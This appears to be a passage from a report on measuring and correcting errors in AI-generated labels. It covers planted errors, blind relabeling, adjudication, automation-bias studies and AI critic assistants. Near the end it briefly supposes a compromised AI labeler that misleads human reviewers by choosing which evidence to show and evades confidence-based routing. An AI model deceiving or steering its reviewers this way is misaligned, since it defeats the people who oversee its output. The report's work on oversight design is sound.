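The labeler's own past errors are the best source of realistic seeds, but the ones that reviewers flagged in earlier audits are mostly easy, so using them overstates the catch rate. Suppose half of a labeler's errors are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 30% catch rate. Reviewers would catch 60% of all errors. Three-quarters of the errors they flag would be easy, so they would catch 75% of seeds drawn from those flags. Taking seeds from a random sample that experts have relabeled blind reduces this bias, though it still leaves out errors that the experts share with the AI.

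Planted errors should look like the labeler's other output. Reviewers can easily spot a reversed label if its original rationale still supports the correct one, and a rationale written by a person may be shorter or better spelled than the rest. Having the same model write a rationale for the wrong label usually solves both problems. Developers should also replace planted errors regularly. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its projected images each year, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether hit rates rose because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognize the images.

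When the natural error rate is low, planting errors at the same rate makes measurement slow. If 2% of the items are planted errors, a reviewer who checks 60 labels an hour needs about 83 hours to see 100 of them. A developer can pool results from several reviewers to estimate the average catch rate sooner, but shouldn't rank or penalize individuals based on only a few planted errors.

Some of the planted items should have labels that experts have confirmed as correct. These controls measure the false-alarm rate, and they stop reviewers from treating every item that looks planted as an error. The airport data had no such controls, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate how often screeners raised false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of rejections, which included many bags rejected for legitimate reasons such as oversized liquids.

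In principle, controls also spare the developer from confirming every flag. Suppose reviewers in the first example flag 230 of the 2,000 ordinary labels, or 11.5%, and 5 of 100 controls. The correction formula gives an error rate of (0.115 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 10%, or 200 errors, as before. But with only 100 controls, the false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%, which would put the error rate between about 0.5% and 14%. When errors are fairly rare, checking the flags is better.

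That check should look for real errors among the flags as well as compare them with the list of planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 documents with five planted errors each and counted any finding that wasn't on the list as a false alarm, even if it was a genuine defect. Under that scoring, 140 correct objections from the reviewers in the first example would have counted as false alarms.

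Finally, the developer has to remove the seeded errors before using the data. The reviewers in the example missed 15 of the 50, so the data now contains 15 wrong labels recorded as approved by a person. Airport machines remove a planted threat from the image once the screener detects it, and the screener then has to inspect the bag again. Similarly, a labeling tool can keep a separate list of seeds and restore the verified label on every one, caught or missed, before any model trains on the batch.

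## Trials of review designs meant to keep judgments independent

Planting known errors shows how many wrong labels reviewers miss. To make their judgments more independent of the AI's, a developer has to change what reviewers see or when they see it. The main options are:

| Design | What the reviewer sees before answering | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shown-label review | the item and the AI's label, often with its rationale | nothing |
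| Delayed rationale | the item and the AI's label | the reviewer sees the rationale and may change the answer |
| Own judgment first | only the item | the reviewer sees the AI's label and may change the answer |
| Blind relabeling | only the item | a program compares the two labels |
| Blind relabeling with blind adjudication | only the item | another person settles disagreements without knowing which label is the AI's |

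Reviewers still commonly see the AI's labels while checking them. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on US rulemaking, one of the researchers checked a sample of AI labels this way and upheld 97 of the 102 that they could decide. *DOCKET* states that this was not a blind re-annotation.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the right ingredient and suggested replacing one with few carbohydrates.

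Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer on their own before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
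|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Making people answer, wait or click before they saw the AI's suggestion more than tripled their success on meals the AI got wrong, without lowering their overall accuracy. But people who never saw a suggestion did much better still on those meals. Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, though with only about 44 people using each design, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

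The people who answered before seeing the AI's answer started in the same position as those without AI. If 49% of them were right at that stage and they ended near the 27% average for forcing designs, they gave up almost half of their correct answers after seeing the AI's. A developer who uses this design should therefore store both answers, because the first is a blind label that can be used to estimate the error rate and the second is useful only for correcting the data.

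Participants tended to trust and prefer the designs under which they performed worse when the AI was wrong. If a developer lets reviewers choose their own tool, they may pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

Experts seem more reluctant to change their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of abnormality in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the AI's findings, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. They changed about 5% of the judgments on which they had disagreed with the AI.

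When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The researchers also looked separately at abnormalities on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference diagnoses are most reliable. There, the radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right:

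| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False alarms when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Missed abnormalities when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

Nineteen people are too few to establish differences this small. Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

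Confidence may explain why the radiologists kept their answers while many crowdworkers seem to have dropped theirs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When the answers differed, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5.

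A stored first answer also lets a developer judge whether each reviewer was right to change or keep it, provided the correct label is known. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. A reviewer who was right when the AI was wrong can keep the first answer (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (over-reliance). A reviewer who was wrong when the AI was right can switch to the AI's answer (correct AI reliance) or keep the first one (incorrect self-reliance). Items where the first answer already matched the AI's can't be used to measure reliance.

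### Reading scans before or with the AI

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls an AI a "concurrent reader" if the radiologist sees its results while interpreting the scan, and a "second reader" if the results appear only afterwards. With the AI as "first reader", the radiologist would only check its results, much like a reviewer of AI labels. The guide says that regulators had not yet licensed that arrangement for clinical work.

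The first two arrangements trade accuracy against time. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, found two studies that compared them directly. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the AI's results after their own reading rather than during it. But seeing the results afterwards made reporting slower than working without AI, while seeing them during the reading made it faster. The review describes concurrent reading as much more practical for busy radiologists.

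Showing radiologists AI results during the reading can also increase false alarms. In studies reviewed in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, showing these results led radiologists to detect more lung cancers (sensitivity rose by 3 to 7 percentage points) but also to flag more people without lung cancer (specificity fell by 6 to 8 points).

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, and their experience made a large difference. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from 30 readings by a few people, but the pattern matches the earlier mammogram experiment.

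### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic examiners also have to judge evidence without being swayed by a colleague's or a computer's conclusion. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier, but told them the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five experts no longer called their pair a match.

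A 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues is closer to AI labeling. Police computers search fingerprint databases and return a list of candidates, with the most similar first. The researchers changed the order of such lists before giving them to 23 examiners. The examiners were more likely to falsely identify a print as a match when it was near the top of a list, even when the true match appeared further down.

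In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner analyzes the fingerprint from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must record any changes. The evidence for the procedure comes mostly from experiments that demonstrate the bias, and few experiments have measured how many errors the procedure prevents.

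Blind verification, in which a second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, has some direct support. In a 2011 study of 169 fingerprint examiners, Bradford Ulery and colleagues reported that a second, independent examination would have detected all of the false identifications and most of the missed matches. The study had no comparison group of verifiers who knew the first conclusion, so it doesn't show how much of this came from blinding.

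A labeling tool could copy the sequence by showing the item, then the AI's label, then its rationale, and saving the reviewer's answer at each stage. The puzzle study described above used much the same order. No published trial seems to have compared annotators who saw a rationale immediately with those who saw it only after committing to an answer.

### What blind labels cost

Developers often avoid blind relabeling because it takes longer. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers removed the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed the labels again for the next 160 texts.

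Reviewers may be copying a fair number of labels even if agreement falls only slightly when the labels are hidden. If agreement had been 78% with the labels shown and 74% without them, for example, the copying rate would have been (0.78 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 15%.

The extra time needed for blind labeling also varies. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time, and the unaided crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were faster than the aided ones, who also had to rate the suggestions. To be cautious, suppose that checking a label shown to the reviewer takes 20 seconds and labeling blind takes 60. In 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, a team can check 1,000 shown labels or produce 333 blind ones.

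If 10% of the AI's labels are wrong, and reviewers who see them catch half of the errors and raise no false alarms, the shown-label audit will estimate an error rate of 5%, plus or minus 1.4 points. If the blind labels are all correct, the blind audit will estimate 10%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The shown-label audit has a smaller margin of error because its sample is larger, but its estimate is half the true rate.

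A much smaller blind sample would still be better. The typical distance between an estimate and the truth combines bias and chance:

√(bias² + e(1 − e)/n),

where e is the share of labels the audit reports as wrong on average and n is the number of labels checked. For the shown-label audit, this is √(0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 5 percentage points. A blind audit has no bias in this example, and reaches the same typical distance with only 35 labels, which take 35 minutes.

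### Settling the disagreements

Real reviewers make mistakes of their own, and in a blind audit these look like errors by the AI. Suppose that the labels have two categories and that blind reviewers mislabel 8% of items, independently of the AI's mistakes. They will disagree with the AI on

0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 9.2% + 7.2% = 16.4% of items.

A developer who counts every disagreement as an AI mistake will overestimate the AI's error rate by 6.4 points, a larger error than the shown-label audit's 5-point underestimate.

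Adjudication can remove most of this excess. If settling a disagreement takes another 120 seconds, each item takes an average of 60 + 0.164 × 120, or about 80 seconds, so the team can cover 251 items in the same 20,000 seconds. A perfect adjudicator would confirm 9.2% of the items as AI errors, plus or minus 3.6 points. The missing 0.8 points are items on which the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake.

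An adjudicator who knows which label is the AI's can also bring back the bias that blind relabeling was meant to remove. If they automatically side with the AI half the time, they will confirm at most 4.6% as errors, slightly less than the shown-label audit found. Hiding the source prevents this deference. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), experts compared a language model's label for a text with the original dataset's label, and the researchers shuffled the two so that the experts couldn't tell which was which.

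Shuffling the human and machine labels hides their source only if they look alike. A rationale or an unusually exact score such as 7.35 would reveal which label came from the machine, so the adjudicator should see only the labels, in the same format. The adjudicator should also be able to mark both as acceptable. The experts in Harris and French's study had this option and used it on about 4% of death certificates.

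Adjudication still misses errors that the reviewers and the AI share, as it did with the death certificates. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, also notes this limitation. If reviewers in this example repeated half of the AI's errors instead of 8%, perhaps because they secretly consulted a similar model, adjudication would confirm an error rate of only 5%, however careful the adjudicator was.

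### When the AI is the better labeler

Blind relabeling becomes less useful as the AI's accuracy surpasses its reviewers', because more of the disagreements are the reviewers' mistakes. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the AI matched the reference diagnoses on 94% of findings. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings disagreed with it on about 11%, so counting every disagreement as an AI error would have nearly doubled the estimate of its 6% error rate. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start disagreed on 9%, which is closer to the true figure because they deferred more.

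*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini on questions from several benchmarks, including graduate-level science, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer among the people was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%, which implies that the reverse was true on about 28%. Replacing the model's answers with the majority's would therefore have introduced about three errors for each one it corrected. The people were not experts, but the model was also far from the strongest available in 2026.

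In principle, the correction formula given earlier still works with weak reviewers, if the developer knows their catch rate c and false-alarm rate f. But it divides the margin of error by c − f. With 333 labels, a true error rate of 10%, and known values of c and f, the results are:

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Disagreements | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 16.4% | 10% ± 4.7 points |
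| 80% | 20% | 26% | 10% ± 7.9 points |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 10% ± 27 points |

The last reviewer gives the developer almost no information, and a reviewer who guesses would give none. Using several reviewers can help if their mistakes differ. In a fact-checking study described below, individual people judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. Majority votes were correct for 80.6% of sentences but used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

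When the goal is to correct data, showing reviewers a strong AI's answers may be better than hiding them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of requirements, and the AI beat unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

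### AI critics and assistants

Another way to help weaker reviewers is to give them a second AI that looks for mistakes. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. They trained it partly on code that people had deliberately added bugs to. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and it found errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

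CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. They therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, and found few errors that the critic had missed. If the critic and the labeler both miss the same kind of error, the reviewer may miss it too.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help interfere least with people's judgment. At Google DeepMind, they had an AI check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers by searching the web, and it judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these 280 to people and accepting the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

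The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts did better when the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected avoided this problem:

| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
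| Catch rate (AI's verdict wrong) | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| False-alarm rate (AI's verdict right) | 28.7% | 20.7% |

The fall in false alarms was statistically significant, but the small rise in the catch rate was not. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, had no significant effect.

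Raters improved with practice, and the help became less useful. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy. Developers should therefore retest an assistant once reviewers know the task well.

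Xu and colleagues found much smaller gains when they extended this work to other tasks. Combining GPT-5-mini with people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, a gain their study was too small to distinguish from zero. They showed another group the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

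Even when the AI gives no verdict, it still selects what the reviewer reads, so a compromised labeler could mislead reviewers by choosing which real quotations to show. Letting reviewers search for themselves, as raters could in Jain and colleagues' study, reduces this risk.

Sending only uncertain items to people creates a larger gap. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them among the 1,638 verdicts that the combined system accepted automatically, so more than half would never have reached a person. The problem could be worse for deliberate manipulation. In Xu and colleagues' tests on detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at showing which of its answers were wrong.

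*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system already in use for moderating videos. It accepts an AI's label if the AI is highly confident, and otherwise asks a person. If the two disagree, a second person labels the video and the majority decides. The developers found little benefit in using more AI labelers instead, because the additional models often gave the same answer as the first. The two people's votes add independent information only if neither has seen the AI's label.

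### Combining blind and shown-label review

Estimating the error rate and correcting the data call for different spot-check designs, so a developer who needs both can divide the review time between them. Suppose the AI has labeled 20,000 items, 10% of them wrongly, and the team has 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for review.

The team spends half of the time on blind relabeling with blind adjudication. At the earlier rate of about 80 seconds per item, it can cover 627 items drawn at random from the whole dataset, including those on which the AI is most confident. If reviewers mislabel 8% of items, the team would report an error rate of 9.2%, plus or minus 2.3 points.

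The other half goes to the items most likely to be wrong, which reviewers check with the label shown. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a filter for finding such items in datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. An AI judge marks each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so that people can start with the most doubtful ones. It also proposes a new translation if it finds a mistake.

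At 20 seconds each, reviewers can check 2,500 items. A random selection of that size would contain 250 errors, and reviewers who catch half would fix 125. But errors were about three times as common among Jain and colleagues' uncertain sentences as in the full set. With a filter that works equally well, about 800 of the 2,500 labels would be wrong, and the reviewers would fix 400. If they also wrongly changed 2% of the correct labels they checked, the dataset's error rate would fall from 10% to about 8.2%.

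The share of items flagged in this second half isn't an error rate, because the filter chose the items and the reviewers saw the AI labels. The blind half should yield about 58 confirmed errors, which the developer can use to estimate how many errors reviewers miss when they see the AI labels. The developer can mix these items, with their original AI labels, into the work of reviewers who haven't seen them. If those reviewers flag 29 of the 58, their catch rate on such errors is probably between 38% and 62%.

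When items go through both kinds of review, the team should draw and label the blind sample first, or give it to different people, because a reviewer who has seen the AI's label for an item can't judge that item blind. If the developer also wants to measure the quality of the corrected dataset, they need a new random blind sample after the corrections, because the first one measured the quality of the AI's original labels.
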